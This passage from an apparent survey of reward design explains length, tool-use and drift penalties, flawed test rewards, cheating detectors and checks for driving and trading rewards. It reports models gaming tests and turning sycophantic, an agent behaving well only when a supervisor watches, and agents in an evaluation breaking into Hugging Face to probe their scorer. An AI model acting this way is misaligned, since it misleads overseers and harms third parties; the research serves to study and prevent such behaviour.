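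Other formulas compare an answer with the rest of its group. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) gives the one used for the model Kimi k1.5, which adds this term to the reward for a correct answer:

0.5 − (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)

Here L_min and L_max are the shortest and longest lengths. A wrong answer receives the same term if it is negative and 0 otherwise, so it can't earn a bonus for being short. If lengths range from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens and a correct answer is worth 1, the total runs from 1.5 for the shortest correct answer to 0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer gets between 0 and −0.5, so even the longest correct answer earns more than any wrong one.

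Developers often try to keep length penalties small. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) trains agents to operate a computer for up to 50 steps. Success earns 1 and failure −1, while the coefficients for a run's length and for reaching the cap are 0.05 and 0.2. These two terms therefore act as tie-breakers between runs with the same outcome.

Under GRPO, though, even a tie-breaker can have a large effect. If a group consists of two correct answers with rewards of 1.00 and 0.95, the standard formula gives them advantages of +1 and −1, as if one had been right and the other wrong. The model may then learn to shorten its answers most on easy questions, where all its answers are correct. A fixed limit doesn't have this effect on answers within the limit, because all the correct ones earn the same reward.

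A bonus for length causes the opposite problem. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reproduced a reward that adds the answer's length divided by the length limit (L / L_max) to the correctness score. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer that fills the limit earns about as much as a very short correct one. The trained model often reached the limit, and its performance fell sharply.

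### Charging and paying for tool use

Developers may also want a model to make fewer tool calls. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that penalizing tool calls heavily early in training can teach a model to avoid tools altogether before it has learned when they help, much as too large a penalty for falling can teach a robot to stand still.

*Screenshots or Tools?* addresses the opposite problem, where agents don't use the tools they have, by giving them a bonus for tool calls. A call earns the bonus only if it succeeds and does more than read information, and repeating it with the same inputs doesn't earn the bonus again. These conditions rule out the simplest loops, such as that of the soccer agent that learned to vibrate beside the ball. An agent could still earn the bonus by making different calls that contribute nothing to the task, so the bonus isn't harmless in the way potential-based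 shaping is.

Extra reward can also depend on the model's reasoning. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, train a language model to pick stocks from daily news. They argue that a model trained only on market returns memorises the stocks that did well in the training period and invents reasons for buying them. In their method, another language model gives a score s from 0 to 1 for how well the evidence, the reasoning and the decision fit together. If r is the portfolio's return above the market index, the reward is

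- r × (0.5 + s), if r is positive
- r × (2 − s), if r is zero or negative

A gain of 4 per cent counts as 6 if the reasoning has a perfect score and as 2 if it scores 0. A loss of 4 per cent counts as −4 if the reasoning has a perfect score and as −8 if it scores 0.

This reduces the reward for a lucky guess, but it may encourage risk. For a bet with equal chances of gaining or losing m per cent, the average reward is m × (s − 0.75), where s is the score. With a score of 1, a 4 per cent bet earns an average reward of 1 point and an 8 per cent bet earns 2, although neither makes money on average. A model that learned to write convincing explanations could raise its reward by choosing more volatile stocks.

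Sun and colleagues report that the method reduced reward hacking and carried over best from the Chinese market to the US one. But they tested it for only four months, and they used the reasoning score both to train the model and to help measure its success.

### Staying close to the original model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward often comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Such a network makes mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit them. A common safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the model as it was before this training:

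maximise E[R] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the current policy and π₀ is the original one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the answers y that the current policy gives. If an answer has become 100 times as likely as before, the logarithm is about 4.6, so with β = 0.1 the penalty for that answer, before averaging, is about 0.46.

The best policy for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(R/β). Suppose cheating earns 1 point more than answering honestly, and the original model cheats once in 10,000 answers. The best policy then cheats about 1.5 per cent of the time with β = 0.2, and 69 per cent of the time with β = 0.1. If the original model cheated once in 100 answers, the best policy would cheat 60 per cent of the time even with β = 0.2.

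The penalty therefore works best against behaviour that was very rare before training and earns little extra reward. It also holds back good behaviour that was equally rare, because it depends only on how training has changed the probabilities.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. The table gives their results for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In the coding task, the model could solve the problem or game the tests it could see. The last column gives results for their own method, which cuts the reward for suspected cheating and keeps the drift penalty.

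| | Before reinforcement learning | No drift penalty | Drift penalty | Reward cut for suspected cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 18.4% |
| Coding problems solved at the first attempt | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 38.4% |
| Sycophancy (giving in when a user disagrees) | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 78.6 |
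| Average length of a summary, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 | 157 |

The drift penalty removed about a quarter of the increase in gaming and two fifths of the increases in sycophancy and length. It also lowered the helpfulness score and the number of problems solved. A larger β would probably have reduced both the cheating and the gains further.

Many developers of reasoning models now omit this penalty. *DAPO* argues that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning, and replaces the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer. The *Skywork* team tested the penalty in their second training stage with β = 0.001. The penalty pulled the model back towards the original, and the model's mathematics score then improved little.

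### Automatic checks can be wrong too

A reward can still be flawed when a program computes it instead of a reward model. Liu and colleagues examined 17,861 software tasks that had already passed the usual check that the tests reject the faulty code and accept the official repair. In 30 per cent of the tasks, the tests also gave full reward to a plausible but wrong repair. In another 1,233 tasks, the tests required behaviour missing from the task description, so a model could lose reward for following its instructions, and Liu and colleagues rewrote those descriptions.

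Loose tests make reward hacking possible, but these figures don't show how often the trained models did it. In controlled comparisons, removing or repairing faulty tasks improved the models' results on new problems. Strengthening the tests also lowered the models' apparent success during training, as one would expect if the old tests had accepted some wrong fixes.

This approach corrects the reward, so the developer doesn't have to recognise cheating while the model trains. But somebody has to find the reward's faults first, and a more capable model may find others.

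### Penalties for detected cheating

When developers can't correct the reward, they can train a detector and reduce the reward for suspicious answers. Beigi and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor,

R′ = R × Aᵏ

where A is the detector's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine and k sets the strictness. With k = 1, a reward of 3 falls to 0.3 if A is 0.1. This is nearly the same formula as the one Byrd used against spoofing, and it also backfires when rewards are negative.

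In experiments by Beigi and colleagues, the method reduced the rate at which the model gamed the tests from 56.9 to 18.4 per cent without lowering the number of problems solved. Results were similar for two other models. They used GPT-4 to classify the cheating and separate tests to measure coding ability, so their evidence is stronger than a low score from the detector used in training. But the trained model still gamed the tests almost five times as often as the original model, and GPT-4 may have missed some cases.

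Some of the benefit came from having better examples of cheating. When Beigi and colleagues used the examples to retrain the reward model instead, gaming fell to 32.3 per cent. The detector therefore seems to provide some further benefit, though both methods depend on examples that resemble the cheating the model would otherwise learn.

As with the spoofing detector, penalties for detected cheating can leave the cheating in place while making it harder to see.

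Beigi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and co-authors, from Anthropic, as evidence that a model that learns to exploit rewards in one setting can go on to misbehave more strategically in others. On this account, the harm starts with rewarding the cheating rather than penalising it.

### The attack of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber-security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

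That fits Dharna and colleagues' broader argument that greater capability can make reward hacking worse. An agent trained to earn high scores has a reason to find out what determines them. But the agents' apparent motive could have come from a penalty, the rule for ending episodes, rewards for earlier exploits or something else in their training, and blaming any one of these is conjecture. The studies of cut-off answers offer firmer evidence about causes, because the researchers changed one training rule and compared the resulting models.

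## How can a reward design be tested before it is trusted?

Most of the failures described so far were discovered after training, when somebody watched what the agent did. But a reward function is a formula, so a designer can calculate the reward for a few well-chosen outcomes before any agent learns from it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues did this for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They reviewed 19 publications and examined ten closely, usually after writing to the researchers for missing details.

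### How many crashes a driving reward allows

For nine of the ten reward functions, Knox and colleagues could calculate the return for a car that reaches its destination, one that drives well until it crashes halfway, and one that stays parked. Anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it on a trip certain to end in a crash. Yet seven of the nine reward functions gave the crashing car a higher return than the parked one. This can happen if the reward for half a trip's progress is larger than the penalty for crashing.

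The other two put the trips in the right order, but their penalties could still be far too small. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculated the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a trip is 10 kilometres long and the returns are 0 for staying parked, 100 for success and −900 for a crash. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected return when p, the chance of success, is 0.9, or one crash in every ten trips. If the crash happens halfway through its trip on average, that is one crash every 95 kilometres. A car that crashes less often than that gets a higher expected return by driving than by staying parked. To raise this break-even distance to a million kilometres, the designer would have to lower the return for a crash to about −10 million.

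Even under the strictest reward function examined, driving was worthwhile for a car that crashed an estimated 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US. The estimate is rough because it multiplies that age group's crash rate by 37 to allow for alcohol, but a tenfold error would still leave a ratio of 200. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all the researchers used in training, so the agents' actual trade-offs may have differed.

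Training can still start with a small collision weight, so that the agent doesn't learn to avoid moving, but Knox and colleagues want the full weight to reflect the risk that people would accept on a real road.

### Eight sanity checks

The comparison of trips and the break-even crash rate are the second and third of eight checks that Knox and colleagues recommend:

1. Does the reward pay for a way of behaving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that this is harmless?
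2. Do people agree that one course of events is better than another, while the reward ranks them the other way round?
3. Does the break-even risk exceed what people would accept?
4. Does the trained agent show a bad habit that the reward encourages?
5. Is an outcome that matters missing from the reward?
6. Do two terms count the same outcome twice?
7. Did the designer adjust the reward by trial and error until the agent did well?
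8. Does the published description leave out the reward function, discount factor, ending conditions or length of a time step?

Failing any of the first four reveals a fault in the reward. The rest are warnings.

Of the 19 publications, 13 clearly rewarded particular ways of driving. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Only one of the ten publications examined closely thoroughly described the items in the last check.

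All eight groups that described their design process used trial and error. Knox and colleagues object that this fits the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training. Designers typically train the final agent for longer, and the reward may then have effects that nobody saw in the shorter runs. The grid search for weights in *A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* carries a similar risk. Knox and colleagues still think it is reasonable to change a reward when the agent's behaviour has taught the designer something about what the task should measure.

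### What chance of losing half the account?

The break-even calculation also works for a trading reward with a drawdown charge. Suppose an agent can stay in cash or take a gamble that gains 1 per cent with probability 1 − q and loses 50 per cent with probability q. Its reward is the profit in per cent, minus λ points for each percentage point by which the drawdown increases. The loss then costs 50 + 50λ points, and the gamble breaks even when

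(1 − q) × 1 = q × (50 + 50λ), or q = 1 / (51 + 50λ)

The agent takes the gamble at any lower probability of loss. The table's last column gives the chance of at least one such loss if the agent takes a break-even gamble every month for a year.

| Weight λ | Break-even chance of losing 50% | Chance over 12 gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96% | 21% |
| 0.05 | 1.87% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.99% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.18% | 2% |
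| 199 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

A weight of 1 penalizes the agent a second time for every loss, but this only halves the acceptable risk. PPO-HRAP, the trading method, uses log returns and a drawdown weight of 0.05. If we ignore its terms for turnover and for following the trading rule, the break-even chance is 1.42 per cent without the drawdown penalty and 1.37 per cent with it, so the penalty would hardly affect this decision.

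If the designer penalises the level of the drawdown every day, the break-even chance depends on how many days remain in the episode. With a weight of 0.05, a 50 per cent loss that lasts for the remaining 100 days adds a penalty of 250 points to the loss itself, and the break-even chance is 0.33 per cent. On the last day, it is 1.87 per cent. The designer should therefore repeat the calculation for several points in the episode.

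The calculation assumes that the agent's training data reflects the true probability of the loss, q. If the training prices contain no crash of that size, the agent learns as though q were zero, and even a weight of 199 makes no difference. The test can show that a penalty is too small, but an agent trained with a penalty that passes may still take the risk.

### Scoring policies written by hand

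A designer can also write a few simple policies and run them in the training environment before training an agent. Useful ones do nothing, end the episode as quickly as possible, or circle repeatedly to collect a bonus. If one of these scores higher than a competent policy, the reward or the ending rule is at fault. In the pit example, ending the episode immediately scores higher than reaching the goal.

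The trading reward, as printed in Yerra and Allam's paper, fails the do-nothing test because a policy that stays in cash scores 0, while an equally weighted portfolio of their stocks scores far below 0. The penalty for a single day at that portfolio's maximum drawdown is about 55 times the reward for its total five-year profit.

Running such policies through the training program is better than scoring them on paper, because the program may clip a penalty from 100 to 1 or treat a time limit as a termination, and neither would appear in the written formula.

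This test finds only the exploits somebody has thought of. Before the StarCraft agents ran off the battlefield, nobody would have written a policy that did so. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest another comparison after training, in which the designer takes a recording of unwanted behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and calculates the return for both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. If the corrected version scores higher, the problem is more likely the learning algorithm, as with the simulated walker that stood still although walking well would have earned more.

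### Logging each term of the reward

An agent's total reward can rise even as it gets worse at the task. Suppose the total per episode grows from 100 to 150 during training. Separate logs for each part of the reward might show that the reward for completing the task fell from 90 to 60 while a bonus for progress rose from 10 to 90.

Knox and colleagues recommend reporting the task's own return separately from the return with shaping. None of the eight closely examined publications that used shaping described the two separately, and only three reported returns at all. Most judged the trained cars by other measures, such as collisions. Readers can't tell from those measures whether a car crashed often because it learned badly or because the reward encouraged it to drive that way.

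In trading, the log should also separate profit before costs from the costs, so that a designer can quickly estimate whether the same trades would still be profitable at twice the fee. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents, warns that a policy can exploit faults in the backtest or its cost model and then fail badly on new data. It says researchers should state their reward, cost assumptions and data periods.

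Logs can't show an outcome that has no term in the reward. The log for Byrd's spoofing agent would have shown trading profits and exchange fees, but not how the agent made the profits.

### A measure that the agent never receives

A designer can catch outcomes missing from the reward by keeping a second score for evaluation only. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test environments built this way. The agent learns from a visible reward, while the researchers judge it by a hidden performance function that captures what they want. If the reward and the performance function differ, the agent may do badly because the reward is incomplete. If they are the same and the agent does badly, it has failed to learn the task or to cope with a change in its surroundings.

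In one environment, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. A box stands in the way, and on the shorter route the agent pushes it somewhere it can't be moved back from. The box doesn't affect the visible reward, but the hidden score subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. Leike and colleagues trained agents in environments of this kind with two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score.

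A hidden total can also mislead. An agent that reaches the goal in ten steps but leaves the box in a corner scores 50 − 10 − 10 = 30, while one that stands still for all 100 steps does no damage and scores −100. Leike and colleagues deliberately made the score cover the task as well as safety, so a designer who wants to know whether an agent is safe should count the violations separately.

Outside toy environments, nobody can write down the complete hidden score, so designers use partial measures such as collisions, maximum drawdown or human ratings. Each time a designer changes the reward after checking these measures, the design fits them a little better, and a good result becomes weaker evidence that the design works.

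The agent may also behave differently during the test. In another of the environments, a supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can tell which. The agent is punished for stepping on a certain tile only when the supervisor is there. It can learn to avoid the tile in those episodes and use it in the rest, and a test that always includes the supervisor would not reveal this.

### Can any simplified reward be safe to maximise?

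In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when raising a proxy reward could never lower the true one. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if the functions rank at least one pair of policies in opposite order.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but less true reward (1 against 2). If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, as long as the robot cleans each room either always or never.

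The problem returns when the robot can act randomly. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1 point under both the proxy and the true reward. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90 per cent of the time earns, on average, 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, even though the second earns more true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. When random policies are included, a pair of rewards can be unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same return. The result also holds when only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic policies are considered. Potential-based shaping meets this condition because it leaves the order of all policies unchanged, but a proxy that omits something important does not meet it.

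For a finite list of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies exist. A designer choosing one of 20 saved policies to deploy has 190 pairs to compare, and anyone who can measure true performance can check whether the proxy ranks each pair correctly. The check does not cover a policy produced by another week of training. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend validating the trained policy itself before deployment, however good the reward looked.

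A hackable reward may still be usable, because the theorem counts every reversal, however trivial, even between policies that training would never reach. For example, a robot that maximises the attic-and-bedroom proxy cleans at least two of the three rooms. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. They cite experiments by Pan and co-authors in which hand-made proxy rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

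### Stopping before the true reward falls

In some reported cases, the true reward rises with the proxy at first and then collapses as training continues. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a rule for stopping training before the collapse.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Changing the policy moves it through the space of these frequencies, and each reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest. At first, training can move straight in the direction in which the proxy reward rises fastest. Eventually it reaches a limit, because no action's frequency can fall below zero, and it has to continue at some angle φ to that direction.

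Suppose the designer knows that the true reward's direction is at most θ away from the proxy's. The angle between the movement and the true reward's direction could then be as large as φ + θ, and if it exceeds 90 degrees, the true reward falls. Training is certain to be harmless only while

cos φ ≥ sin θ

The left side, which can be measured, is the proxy reward gained per unit of movement as a share of the largest gain possible. Training should stop when this share drops below 17 per cent if θ is 10 degrees, or below 50 per cent if θ is 30 degrees.

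Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments with randomly generated reward functions. The true reward eventually fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments without the rule. It never fell when the rule was used, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The 19.3 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often this would happen with rewards that people write, because their errors are less random.

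The rule is difficult to apply because the designer has to estimate θ, the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the estimate is too low, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, which may be expensive, and measuring the frequencies also takes a lot of work in a large environment. A trading firm would probably struggle to put a reliable upper limit on the angle between last year's profit and what its investors want. It could instead stop training when a hidden measure starts to fall. That gives no guarantee, and the firm would need a different measure for the final test, because the first one helped to choose the policy.

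### Reviewing a reward function as a risk policy

In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) propose that financial firms give a reward function the same review, approval and version control as any other risk policy. People outside the team that built the agent would have to approve the reward function. They would ask in which market conditions the objective fails, whether its time horizon suits investments the firm may have to sell quickly, and who approved the use of borrowed money.

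Their clearest example is an agent that blocks suspicious payments. If the penalty is 0.1 for declining a genuine payment and 1 for approving a fraudulent one, the agent should decline whenever the probability of fraud exceeds 0.1 / 1.1, or 9.1 per cent. If the harm to a wrongly refused customer is really 0.3, the threshold should be 23 per cent. A reviewer can check this break-even calculation without understanding the neural network. Recording each change to the two penalties would also show when somebody had altered the policy and called it a routine update.

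Under the proposal's 90-day plan for trading, firms first list their AI systems, then install monitoring and an automatic shutdown outside the agent's control, and submit the reward function for review only in the last month. That order seems wrong. The monitor raises an alarm when an agent departs from its approved behaviour, so, as Aldridge and Krawciw point out, it will report a policy that was flawed from the start as stable. Their plan for payments has the costs reviewed before anyone sets the monitor's alarm levels, which would make sense for trading too.

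Evidence that firms work this way is hard to find. Aldridge and Krawciw tested their monitor on artificial data and drew their review questions for trading from the forced share sale of a hedge fund run by people. In the regulatory filings of 100 of the largest US money managers, they found that 75 disclosed using AI and 24 of those disclosed a formal governance policy. Some of the others may have unpublished policies, and a general AI policy doesn't show that anyone has reviewed a reward function. In their informal LinkedIn poll, 88 per cent of the finance professionals who responded reported having no working governance framework for AI agents, but the respondents selected themselves.

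In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, lists misaligned or poorly designed reward functions among the risks of AI agents. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the report says that firms considering AI agents should adopt controls specific to those agents.

The position is less clear for banks. Aldridge and Krawciw model their review on 2011 US guidance on managing the risks of financial models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that guidance in April. Generative and agentic AI are "not within the scope of this guidance", according to the accompanying bulletin quoted in American Banker, but the consultancy Patomak says other AI models are still covered. Whether the new guidance covers a trading agent trained by reinforcement learning therefore depends on whether the agent counts as agentic, and a bank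 could argue either way. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to request information on AI models, including agentic ones.
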